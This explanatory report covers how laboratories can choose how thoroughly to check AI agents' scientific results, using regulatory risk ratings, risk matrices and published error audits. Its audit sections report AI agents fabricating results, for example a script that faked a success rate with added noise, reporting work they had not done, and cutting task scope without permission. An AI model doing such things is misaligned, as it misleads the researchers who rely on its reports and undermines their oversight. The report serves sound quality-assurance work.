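# Deciding how thoroughly to check AI-produced scientific results

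## Why AI-produced results cannot all be checked in full

Laboratories now hand many scientific analyses to AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with access to tools such as a code interpreter, a database or a web search. An agent can finish an analysis within minutes or hours, but a trained person still needs hours, sometimes days, to check whether it is right. A laboratory that uses agents heavily therefore soon has more results than its staff can check. It has to choose which results to check thoroughly, which to check quickly and which to use without checking. Here, a "result" means any single output that can be right or wrong, such as an analysis with its conclusion, or a proof.

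Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes an agent that receives a goal and some tools, breaks the goal into steps, runs several processes in parallel and corrects some of its own errors. To analyse data, the agent opens the files and reads the column names and formats. It then writes a script, runs it, reads the output or error message, and rewrites the script until it works, before writing up a conclusion. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, describe a pathology system called SPARK that works much like this. Its language model proposes tissue features that might predict a genetic property of a tumour and turns each proposal into code, which the system tries on ten small image tiles. If the code fails, a code-review agent receives the error message and tries up to three times to fix it.

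A loop of this kind removes code that crashes, but not code that runs and computes the wrong thing. A script that drops every patient with a missing value, or reads pounds as kilograms, finishes without an error message. One mistake can also undermine work that is otherwise sound. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on the Co-Scientist agent, says in the Google DeepMind article that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate the whole output.

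### What a check involves

In a full independent check, a qualified person re-derives or reruns the result without relying on the agent's own account of it. For an analysis, that means going back to the raw data, deciding how the question should be answered, reading or rewriting the code, comparing the numbers and judging whether the conclusion follows from them. Reading only the agent's summary is not enough to check the result. Lotz and Wenzel point out that a model's explanations do not reliably reflect how it produced an output, and that the logs of its steps are usually too long for anyone to read.

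A spot check is a brief inspection of selected parts of one result. The reviewer might recompute one number, confirm the sample size, or open the data behind one figure.

In a sample check, the reviewer examines some of the results in a batch to estimate the quality of the whole batch, not just of the results examined. A batch is a set of results that the same agent, model version and pipeline produced. The results outside the sample remain unexamined.

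An automated check uses software to rerun the code, test whether values fall in a possible range, or verify a proof line by line. Such checks take little enough effort to run on everything, but Gusev and Bernal Neira, two researchers at Purdue University, note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) that they cannot establish whether the agent computed the right thing in the first place. The checking software can also be faulty. Gusev and Bernal Neira set large groups of agents to work on optimization theory and several physical sciences. The agents built a pipeline that produced lower bounds for optimization problems, along with certificates for a separate program to check, and at first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark models. A later audit, also carried out by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After the repair, only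 188 of the old records passed, and a fresh run certified 203. The audit showed that some of the original bounds had lacked a valid justification, though it did not show any of them to be false.

### Output against reviewers' hours

The same Purdue experiment shows most clearly how much faster agents can produce results than people can check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira paid 800 dollars a month in subscriptions and gave their agents a scope, access to literature and software, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers and 8 proposed programmes of experiments. If each of these 53 items took three working days to review, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to review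 them all. The three days are an assumption, as nobody has timed the work, but the two researchers think the figure is more likely too low than too high.

Other groups report similar proportions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites the builders of the ScientistTwo system, who generated 86 papers and had human reviewers read 33. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), five runs each produced a full paper draft in 6.5 to 11.7 hours of active work, with no research advice from a person. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), which tested an earlier and weaker system, put the computing cost of a machine-written manuscript at about 6 dollars and the human effort at about 3.5 hours, mostly an undergraduate's. Those hours covered templates and starting ideas as well as review, and the experiments were simple.

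Measured times for expert checking are rarer. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals, or nearly ten minutes per criticism and 5.7 hours per paper. They were only deciding whether other reviewers' points held up. Re-deriving the papers' results would presumably have taken much longer. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of agents in chip design, notes that a plausible argument may take hours to reconstruct, and that working out what it adds can take further reading.

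Scientists report that checking AI output takes up their working time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who save time with AI said they spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. In an OpenAI survey of 251 scientists, about 45% said that having to check or correct answers limited ChatGPT's usefulness, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*. Both figures are self-reported, and the OpenAI report has not been peer reviewed.

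A laboratory cannot count on journals to catch errors it misses. Submissions to Elsevier rose by about 20% in 2025 and those to Springer Nature by more than 30%, according to publishers' figures collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). In one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. Much of that decline came before agents could write papers, so AI is adding to an existing shortage of reviewers. Achim also presents an economic model of why the shortage may get worse. Editors decide which papers get attention partly by visible features such as ambition and scope, because these used to be hard to fake. Once they become easy to fake, weak work can imitate strong work, and editors use scarce review time telling the two apart. A laboratory that sorted its agents'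 results by how thorough they looked would have the same problem.

AI agents can do some of the reviewing. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper, and newer models have appeared since. But pairs of AI reviewers raised the same points far more often than pairs of humans did (21.0% against 3.1%), so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent's reviews of its own papers included the faults that human experts considered most damning, but gave them no more weight than the many minor ones, so someone still had to identify which mattered. Agent review can shorten a person's work on each result, and in some fields it may come to replace that work, but a laboratory has to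 measure how well the agents review before relying on them.

### Why validating the agent is not enough

Laboratories validate instruments such as blood analysers against reference standards, then trust thousands of readings without re-checking each one. It would be natural to treat AI agents the same way, testing an agent thoroughly once and then accepting what it produces.

Lotz and Wenzel explain why this approach does not work as well for AI agents. Validation works for the analyser because its task is fixed and the reference samples represent that task. An agent that works on research questions receives a different task with every call. A good score on last month's gene expression analyses is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent will do on this month's survival analysis, which requires a different method and uses data with different defects.

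A laboratory can validate an agent's individual tools, such as an image-analysis model or a database query, because each has a fixed job. This does not validate how the agent chooses which tools to call, selects their inputs, and combines the answers. Lotz and Wenzel see no automatic way to test whether those choices are right once the information comes from several databases or clinical systems. Documenting each intermediate step and naming its source can at least shorten the human review.

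Gusev and Bernal Neira are more hopeful. They argue that a field can measure an agent's record directly by having experts check a random sample of the claims that agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the model changes. For a laboratory that runs many similar analyses on similar data, this comes fairly close to validating an instrument. But an error rate describes a class of results, so if an audit finds that 5% of a class of 500 is wrong, the laboratory can expect about 25 wrong results without knowing which ones they are. Whether it needs to know depends on how it plans to use the results.

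### How likely an error is, and what it costs

The whole decision therefore depends on how likely a result is to be wrong and on what the laboratory loses if it relies on a wrong one. The error rate is the share of results in a class that are wrong in a way that matters for their use, and the stakes are the loss from relying on a wrong result.

Error rates vary with the task. When AI models cite sources, *Research with AI Agents* reports that roughly a quarter to a half of the citations do not support the claim, even for current models with web search. The stakes vary far more, and they depend little on the size of the mistake. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that NASA lost the 125-million-dollar Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because thruster data in pound-based units was treated as metric. Among 1,291 reports of weight-related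 medication errors in Pennsylvania, 23.2% involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. None of these cases involved AI. The same mistake does almost no harm in an exploratory plot that nobody uses again.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) puts both quantities into a small model of checking, and a short calculation gives its main results. Suppose that a result is wrong with probability *p*, that an undetected error costs *D* hours of later work, and that finding an error that is there takes κ hours on average. If a checker sets aside *t* hours, the chance that an error exists and survives the check is *p* × e^(−*t*/κ). The expected cost of the result, counting the checking time and the likely damage together, is then *t* + *pD* × e^(−*t*/κ), which is lowest at

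*t* = κ × ln(*pD*/κ).

If *pD*, the expected loss, is smaller than κ, the best checking time is zero. For an error that would waste 40 hours (*D*) and takes one hour to find (κ), the best checking time is about 1.4 hours when the error probability (*p*) is 10%. At 20% it is only about 2.1 hours, because it grows with the logarithm of the error probability. At 2% the expected loss is 0.8 hours, which is less than κ, so the result is not worth checking.

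Misjudging the error rate can waste time that does not appear on a checker's time sheet. A checker who believes the rate is 5% when it is really 10% spends 42 minutes less on each result and looks more productive. But the extra errors that get through take up an average of an hour per result, so the laboratory loses a net 18 minutes on each. The model is simplified, because real checkers do not find errors at a steady rate and few laboratories could estimate *D*. It still shows why checking everything to the same depth means spending too long on some results and not long enough on others.

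### An invented laboratory

There is little documentation of how laboratories divide their checking. The surveys record how much time scientists say they spend, but not which results they check or how thoroughly. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that a person needs to reproduce a run. Some AI use is missing from laboratories' records altogether. Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, reports that 45% of 150 scientists use public AI tools through personal accounts, although the survey was by a vendor of laboratory software. The nearest published parallel is in software, where some teams have a person review only the changes they judge risky and leave the rest to tests and agents, according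 to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

This example uses invented figures because no real laboratory's figures are available. A laboratory receives 600 agent-run analyses a month, and its reviewers have a combined 240 hours a month to check them. A full independent check takes 4 hours and a spot check takes half an hour, though real times would vary a good deal between analyses.

| What the result is for | Results per month | Hours to check all in full | Hours to spot-check all |
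|---|---|---|---|
| A paper or a major decision | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Choosing the next experiments | 80 | 320 | 40 |
| Exploration | 500 | 2,000 | 250 |
| Total | 600 | 2,400 | 300 |

Checking every result in full would take ten times the hours that the hypothetical laboratory has. Even a half-hour check of each result would exceed the available time by 60 hours. If the reviewers did only full checks, they could finish 60 results a month, fewer than the 100 that feed into a paper, a major decision or the next experiments.

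## Rating what depends on a result

The hypothetical laboratory's 600 monthly analyses fall into three groups by purpose. Purpose is a rough guide to the stakes, but one analysis may settle a decision on its own while another with the same purpose only agrees with evidence the laboratory already has. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes a method for rating this difference. The document advises companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality.

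The FDA document is a draft and is not binding. The comment period closed in April 2025. More than a year later, Henderson (2026), in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, reported that the agency had not finalised the document. The US health department's guidance portal listed it as a draft in late July 2026.

The draft also excludes drug discovery and any use that does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study, such as drafting a submission. It therefore does not cover most of what a research laboratory does. The laboratory can still use the method, and the draft may later apply to some of its results, such as an early analysis that a company cites in an application. Henderson advises companies to write down what an AI model is for well before they draft a submission, and notes that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does not exclude discovery from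 its own framework. According to *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (Spontoni, 2026), the principles that the two agencies published jointly in January 2026 also cover early research.

### The seven steps

The FDA framework has seven steps. The agency illustrates the first three with two hypothetical products. One of them, Drug A, can cause a life-threatening reaction.

1. The company defines the question that the model will help to answer. For Drug A, the question is which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation in a clinic.
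2. It defines the context of use: what the model does, how the company will use the output, and what other evidence it will consider. Drug A's model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and nothing else determines who goes home.
3. It assesses the model risk, which is the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm.
4. It plans how to show that the output is credible. The plan describes the model, the data behind it and a test on independent data. If a person will work with the model, the test should measure how well the two perform together.
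5. It carries out the plan.
6. It documents the results and any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is adequate for this use. If not, the company can bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls that reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use.

The rating in step 3 determines how much work the later steps involve. The agency may ask for very little information about some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria.

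A company applies these steps to a model, often one that it will use many times, whereas a laboratory has to rate individual results. The first three steps are easy to apply to results too, because they concern a question and a decision. Instead of the remaining four, the laboratory chooses how thoroughly to check the result, checks it, records the check and decides whether to use the result.

### Model influence and decision consequence

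Model risk has two components. Model influence is how much the decision depends on the AI's output rather than on other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA recommends rating the two separately and combining them in a risk matrix, a grid in which the overall rating rises with either one.

For Drug A both ratings are high, and so is the overall risk. The model's output alone determines where participants are monitored, and a participant wrongly sent home could have a life-threatening reaction far from treatment. The agency's other example, Drug B, is an injectable drug sold in multi-dose vials. An AI system examines images of every vial to check the fill volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch,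 so the agency rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

The low rating is easier to defend for the batch than for a single vial. Suppose one vial in 1,000 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20 vials from a batch of 10,000. The batch contains about ten underfilled vials, but the sample has only about a 2% chance of including any of them. Measuring 20 vials would reveal a filling machine that had been wrong all day, but the AI system is effectively the only check for an isolated fault in one of the other 9,980. Similarly, a laboratory should not rate an agent's influence on a particular decision as low just because someone checks a few other results from the same batch.

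A practical way to rate a result's influence is to ask whether the decision would change if the result had come out the other way. If three earlier experiments point to the same choice, the decision probably would not change. But that evidence has to be independent, because two analyses that use the same faulty script will agree even when both are wrong.

The rating leaves out how likely the model is to be wrong. The FDA states that model risk is not intrinsic to the model, so a very accurate model can still have a high rating if a lot depends on it. A laboratory has to estimate the error rate separately.

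### Related schemes in engineering and government

The FDA acknowledges that the main ideas in the first three steps come from V&V 40, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for physics-based models of medical devices, such as a simulation of blood flowing through a pump. The agency could reuse the standard's rating for AI because the rating concerns the decision, not how the model works. The evidence that makes a model credible does depend on how it works, so the agency wrote its own list for that part, including training data and the independence of test data.

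Regulators have already adopted a similar rating method for conventional models, though the guidance that applies the method to AI remains a draft. *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), known as M15, covers mathematical and statistical models that predict a drug's effects, and it too combines model influence with the consequence of a wrong decision. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree common guidelines. The council adopted the final text on 29 January 2026, with few significant changes from M15's draft, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts M15 guideline*. The FDA has since issued it as final guidance in *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*.

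The FDA is considering something similar for medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a discussion paper from August 2026 proposes to rate a device by how independently it acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Independence also matters in a laboratory, because a scientist can notice that an agent's recommended experiment makes no sense before it is run, but not if the agent sends instructions straight to a robot.

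*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) sets out the UK government's broader scheme for checking the analysis behind its own decisions. The scheme applies to almost any calculation. *Quality assuring analysis*, a guide for government analysts, covers spreadsheets, machine-learning models and sums on the back of a napkin. The effort spent on quality assurance should be proportionate to the risks of the intended use. In an early draft of the 2025 edition, the chapter *Proportionality* requires some assurance for all analysis, and more when the work is larger, more complex or could have a greater effect.

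This differs from the FDA's method because the size and complexity of an analysis mainly affect how likely it is to contain a mistake, which the FDA leaves out of its risk rating. A single combined rating is convenient, but it hides why a result needs attention. A laboratory can respond to high stakes by gathering other evidence before it acts, but if the error rate is high, it may do better to repair the agent's pipeline. The AQuA Book draft also requires the person who assures an analysis to be independent of the analyst, and how separate they must be depends partly on how important the output is. By that standard, a laboratory should not let the agent that produced an important result be its only reviewer.

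### Reversibility, later exposure and dependence

These schemes mostly concern decisions that someone makes at a definite moment, such as whether to release a batch of vials. In research, one result leads to another, and the harm an error does depends on what happens before anyone notices it. A laboratory therefore has to ask further questions.

One factor is whether a decision based on the result can be reversed. If an agent recommends the wrong chemical reagent, the laboratory can order another, but it cannot recover the last of a patient's tumour sample after a recommended experiment has used it up. Publication is only partly reversible, since a journal can retract a paper but other groups may already have built on it.

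How thoroughly to check a result also depends on whether a later experiment will expose an error anyway. The FDA notes that some risk-management tools take account of how easily people can detect a harm. If an agent wrongly predicts that a compound kills bacteria and the laboratory tests the compound the following week, it wastes one test but learns that the prediction was wrong. A later experiment helps only if it can reveal the mistake. If the agent mixed up the labels on two samples and the next experiment uses the same labels, the second result may confirm the first despite the error.

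Wrong negative results are particularly hard to discover. If the agent wrongly concludes that a compound does nothing, the laboratory drops it and runs no further tests. A recommendation to stop therefore sometimes deserves more checking than a recommendation to go ahead, even though stopping seems more cautious.

The remaining question is how many later results build on this one. A dataset that an agent cleaned in a few minutes may look like a routine intermediate product. If five new analyses a week use it, an error found after two weeks affects ten analyses, and one found after six weeks affects 30. The count should include indirect uses, such as an analysis that relies on a figure from one of those 30. To make that count, the laboratory has to record which files and earlier results each analysis used.

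What depends on a result can also change after the first rating. A result that began as an exploratory plot may become the reason for a grant application six months later. The laboratory should rate a result again when someone uses it for a new purpose.

### Three results from the invented laboratory

A rough calculation can combine these questions. Let *q* be the chance that later work exposes an error early, *E* the hours lost if it does, and *L* the hours lost if it does not. The stakes, as an expected loss in hours, are then

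*qE* + (1 − *q*)*L*.

A wrong result does no damage if the laboratory would have made the same decision without it. Let *m*, the model influence, be the chance that the wrong result changes the decision. The expected cost of an undetected error, which is the *D* in the earlier model of checking time, is

*D* = *m* × [*qE* + (1 − *q*)*L*].

The hypothetical laboratory applies this to three results. The first is an agent's ranking of 300 genes by how closely their activity follows resistance to a cancer drug. A scientist will use it alongside the published literature to decide what to read about. The second is an agent's recommendation of which gene to switch off in the next cell experiment. The third is the main finding of a paper, that a group of genes predicts which patients respond to the drug. All the figures are invented.

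| Result | Influence (*m*) | Chance of early exposure (*q*) | Hours lost if exposed early (*E*) | Hours lost if not (*L*) | Cost of an undetected error (*D*), hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory ranking | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5 | 40 | 1.7 |
| Choice of next experiment | 0.6 | 0.8 | 60 | 200 | 53 |
| Paper's main finding | 1.0 | 0.3 | 150 | 1,000 | 745 |

The stakes for the choice of experiment are 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 88 hours. Multiplying by an influence of 0.6 gives about 53 hours. The figure for the paper counts only the laboratory's own time. It excludes any harm to patients or to other groups that rely on the paper, and hours are a poor unit for harm to patients.

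Even if the ranking were certain to be wrong, a full check would take four hours and could save only 1.7. For the choice of experiment, a check that catches every error saves more time than it takes, on average, once the chance of an error exceeds about 7.5% (4 divided by 53). For the paper's main finding, the threshold is only about 0.5%. The laboratory therefore hardly needs to know the error rate to decide about the ranking or the paper, but it needs a reasonable estimate for the experiment.

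The first of these ratings could change if later work depends on the result. If 30 later analyses used the gene ranking as their input and each needed 1.5 hours of repair, the repairs would add 45 hours. The time lost to an undetected error would then rise from 1.7 to about 47 hours, almost as much as for an error in the choice of experiment.

### How a risk matrix can mislead

Few laboratories will estimate all these quantities for every result. Many will prefer a risk matrix with labels such as low, medium and high. In the example, a matrix would probably rank the three results correctly, because they are so far apart. It works less well for results that are close together or that score high on one scale and low on the other.

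In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the mathematical problems with matrices that combine the frequency of a harm with its severity. His argument also applies to model influence and decision consequence if their product stands for the expected loss. Suppose a laboratory rates both on scales from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A result rated 0.51 on both lands in the top cell, although the product is only 0.26. A result rated 0.49 for influence and 0.99 for consequence does not reach the top cell, although its product is 0.49. The laboratory would give more attention to the result with roughly half the expected loss.

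A matrix also hides large differences within a cell. A result rated 1.0 on both scales shares the top cell with the one rated 0.51 on both, though its product is almost four times as large. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs receive the same rating rather than being ranked in the wrong order.

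Outright reversals can be rare. If the ratings are spread evenly over both scales and are independent of each other, a result from the top cell has a smaller product than a result from a neighbouring cell in only about 2% of pairs. Reversals become much more common when one rating tends to fall as the other rises. Cox gives an example in which the two ratings always add up to 0.75. A result rated 0.375 on both scales then falls in the bottom cell, where both ratings are below 0.5, and has a product of 0.14. A result rated 0.60 and 0.15 falls in a middle cell and has a product of 0.09. Under this pattern, every result in a middle cell has a smaller product than every result in the bottom cell, so choosing at random would do better than following the matrix.

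A matrix is least reliable when the agent's influence tends to fall as the consequence of the decision rises. This could easily happen in research laboratories, because scientists usually gather more evidence before an important decision than before a minor one. A minor exploratory choice may depend entirely on one agent's output, while a costly experiment has support from several sources.

Matrices are still defensible. They are quick to use, and a laboratory can record a rating and its reason in two lines, which a colleague or an inspector can later question. Numerical estimates may also be less precise than they look. If nobody can tell an influence of 0.49 from one of 0.51, multiplying the numbers will not remove the uncertainty. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating with the agency before they run their tests, and a grid with a few labels is easier to discuss than a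 formula whose inputs are guesses.

This defence holds when the classes differ by a wide margin and everything in a class can receive the same check. In the example, an undetected error in the choice of experiment does about 30 times as much damage as one in the ranking, and an error in the paper does 14 times as much damage as one in the choice of experiment. Even a badly mistaken estimate would not change that order. When more results fall in the top cell than the reviewers can check, a matrix gives no way to choose among them. It is also a poor guide near a cut-off, or when one rating is high and the other low. In these cases the laboratory should estimate the hours at risk.

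Rating all 600 analyses at five minutes each would take 50 of the reviewers' 240 hours a month. Rating only the 100 that are not exploratory would take a little over eight hours. The 500 exploratory results can share one default rating, as long as the laboratory revisits any result that other work starts to rely on.

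## Estimating how often each kind of result is wrong

The hypothetical laboratory most needs to know how often results like its choice of next experiment are wrong, where a full check saves time only if the error rate is above about 7.5%. To estimate the rate for a class of results, it has to check some of them in full and count the errors. Other signals, such as whether repeated runs agree, can help it judge a single result, but are hard to interpret unless it knows how common errors are in that class.

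Several groups have published audits of AI-produced research, with failure rates ranging from less than 1% to 100%. The rates vary partly because the audits cover different agents and tasks, and partly because they count different things.

### Computation and interpretation

The audit closest to everyday laboratory analysis concerns Kosmos, an agent system from Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective. It runs data analyses and literature searches in parallel for up to 12 hours, then writes three or four reports that cite the code or paper behind every statement.

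In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They sorted the statements into data analysis, literature review, and synthesis (interpretations that combine findings). Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported or refuted, without access to Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. For each data-analysis statement, the experts wrote their own analysis of the same dataset, which is close to a full independent check.

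The scientists rated 79.4% of the statements as supported: 47 of 55 from data analysis (85.5%), 23 of 28 from the literature (82.1%) and 11 of 19 syntheses (57.9%). One refuted data-analysis statement reported a very strong correlation between two measurements in mouse brains. The evaluator found only a weak correlation that was not statistically significant. The agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. A refuted synthesis from Kosmos described a small shift in brain fats as an adaptation to cold, but the evaluator doubted that the shift was large enough to matter.

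The 57.9% figure for syntheses may be too high, because evaluators had to assume that the findings behind each interpretation were correct and judged only whether the interpretation followed. If a synthesis rests on one data analysis and the two kinds of error are independent, both are right about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.495). Data analysis statements could also pass without their exact numbers matching, so a laboratory that acts on those numbers would find more errors.

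The samples are small. If one more literature statement had been judged supported, the gap between literature and data analysis would have disappeared, and changing two synthesis verdicts would have moved the synthesis figure by more than ten percentage points. One or two verdicts can't explain the larger gap between synthesis and the other two types, but all the statements come from three reports, and one unusually bad report could account for much of that gap.

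The developers chose the reports and Edison staff coordinated the evaluation, although Mitchener and colleagues call the evaluators independent. The paper credits ten co-authors, one of them an Edison employee, with evaluating Kosmos's output, but they may not have judged these 102 statements.

### Papers that do not match their code

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to audit 144 AI-written papers. The agent extracts each numerical result and figure label as a separate claim and compares it with the code released alongside the paper. If the agent can't check a claim by reading the code, it runs the code.

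Of 6,978 claims, the agent verified 50.0% and could not verify 28.8% because the relevant code was missing or insufficient. It classed the remaining 21.2% as fabrications, meaning that the paper did not match the code or its output, whatever the reason. Most of these (16.8% of all claims) came from experiments that the code did not carry out as described. Another 3.0% of claims misreported results, and 1.4% involved the wrong data. One paper, for example, reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its script had generated that figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without measuring any successes.

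The 21.2% is an average over four very different sources. Three are automated research systems, and the fourth is Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author.

| Source of papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
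| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The accepted conference papers had a much lower fabrication rate than the rejected ones, but more than two-thirds of the claims in the accepted papers could not be verified. The error rate for the whole audit could be anywhere from 21.2%, if every unverifiable claim is right, to 50.0%, if every one is wrong. A laboratory will face the same problem if its agents do not save their code and logs. It should count the results it cannot check as a separate category instead of leaving them out.

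The table also shows that errors cluster. An AI Scientist paper contains about 42 claims on average. If each had an independent 13.9% chance of being wrong, almost every paper would contain at least one fabrication, but fewer than half do. A shortcut in the code can spoil many numbers in one paper and leave other papers unaffected. A laboratory therefore cannot calculate the share of wrong analyses from the share of wrong claims, and should count errors in the unit it makes decisions about.

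The audit probably missed some errors. Human experts checked only the claims that the agent had flagged in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of 144, so the agent rarely raised a false alarm, but this check doesn't measure how many errors it overlooked. When Chen and colleagues tried a different coding agent on the same 30 papers, it raised more false alarms, but the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 flags, nearly twice as many as the first agent's. The two agents may have divided the papers into claims differently, but the full audit could still have missed a large share of the mismatches. A claim that the audit verified may also be scientifically wrong.

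### Longer and more original tasks

Agents do much worse when they must carry a whole project from question to finished paper. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for unpublished ideas for follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. The scientists also set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents then attempted all 15 follow-ups, taking about 14 hours per paper.

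None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed this check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed it on every paper.

The 84% failure rate can't be compared with an error rate per statement, because a paper failed if it failed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own, which it may have graded more leniently.

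One likely reason for the poor results is that a long project gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and any error makes the conclusion wrong, a ten-step project will be right about 82% of the time and a thirty-step project about 55%. This calculation is crude, because agents correct some errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, for example, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case.

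Long tasks can also lead an agent to change what it was asked to do. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and Agents4Science accepted the paper from the fourth. In one failed attempt, the agent was supposed to combine two published methods, but it ran into time limits after 1% of the training steps and switched to a simpler design. Agents also lost track of settings from the original plan and made up their own. The models date from 2025, so three failures in four is not a current error rate. But agents in Lee and colleagues' much newer test also reduced the scope of their tasks without permission.

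AI agents make a different kind of error on original questions. In the two main tests of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents did all the engineering and supplied code to reproduce every result, but the papers' original authors scored the work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a handful of signals for detecting a change in a model's data and, when none worked, concluded that no signal of that kind could. Rerunning its code would have confirmed the numbers without showing that the conclusion was unjustified.

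Two rejections are not enough to estimate an error rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own answers to the same questions, and also objected to weak originality and unclear writing. Repeating one test with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar problems, so the result does not seem specific to one model.

Together, the audits suggest that interpretation goes wrong more often than computation, and that long or original projects go wrong more often than short, familiar analyses. The audits differ in their agents, fields and standards, and none isolates these factors. A laboratory can use the audits to decide how to divide its results into classes, but not to calculate how much riskier one class is than another.

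### Why another laboratory's rate may not apply

If an agent answers 80% of the questions correctly on BixBench, a benchmark for computational biology, its error rate on the benchmark is 20%, but its error rate on a laboratory's own work may be different. The rate could be higher if the laboratory's data are messier than the benchmark's, or lower if the benchmark's designers chose unusually hard questions. A benchmark also needs questions with answers that someone can mark, and many research questions have no such answer. Finally, the score measures the performance of a particular combination of model, tools and instructions.

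Real audits have a similar problem, because the user affects the error rate. Collaborators got the best results from Kosmos when their data were clearly labelled and properly normalised. In one published run, on solar cells, the instructions warned Kosmos that it had previously miscalculated a measure of cell performance from the raw data, and told it to use a summary table instead. A laboratory unaware of this problem could have had more errors with the same system.

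Public examples may also be unusually good, because a developer can submit many papers to a conference and announce only the acceptances, as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out. A laboratory that uses an agent every day gets all of the agent's output, not just the best.

Published error rates are still better than a guess when a laboratory has no record of its own. The laboratory should give them little weight, so that a few dozen local checks can outweigh them.

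### Building a local record

The laboratory first defines a class of results, such as comparisons of gene activity between two groups of samples, run by one agent and model version on data in one format. It should also decide in advance what counts as an error. A wrong decimal place in a figure may not matter, but a wrong ranking of genes does if the laboratory chooses its next experiment from the top of the list.

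Reviewers then check some of the results in full and record every outcome, even when the result is correct. If they check only results that look suspicious, they will overestimate the error rate, and if they choose results that are easy to check, they will probably underestimate it. It helps to record separately whether each result's computation was right and whether its conclusion followed, because a single verdict would not show the laboratory whether to repair a script or have a scientist rewrite the conclusions.

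Reviewers miss some errors, so if they find errors in 4% of results but catch only 80% of errors, the true rate is about 5% (4 divided by 0.8). The laboratory can estimate the catch rate by asking a second person to re-check a few results without seeing the first verdict. The estimate will be too high if both people tend to overlook the same problems.

Narrower classes of results give more relevant error rates, but it takes longer to collect enough checked results in each one. In the invented laboratory, 40 full checks at four hours each would take 160 of the 240 hours that reviewers have in a month. Doing ten a month would take 40 hours a month, but the agent might change before the four months were over. The laboratory could collect evidence faster by merging similar classes, at the risk of averaging a reliable task with an unreliable one.

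### Updating the rate as checks come in

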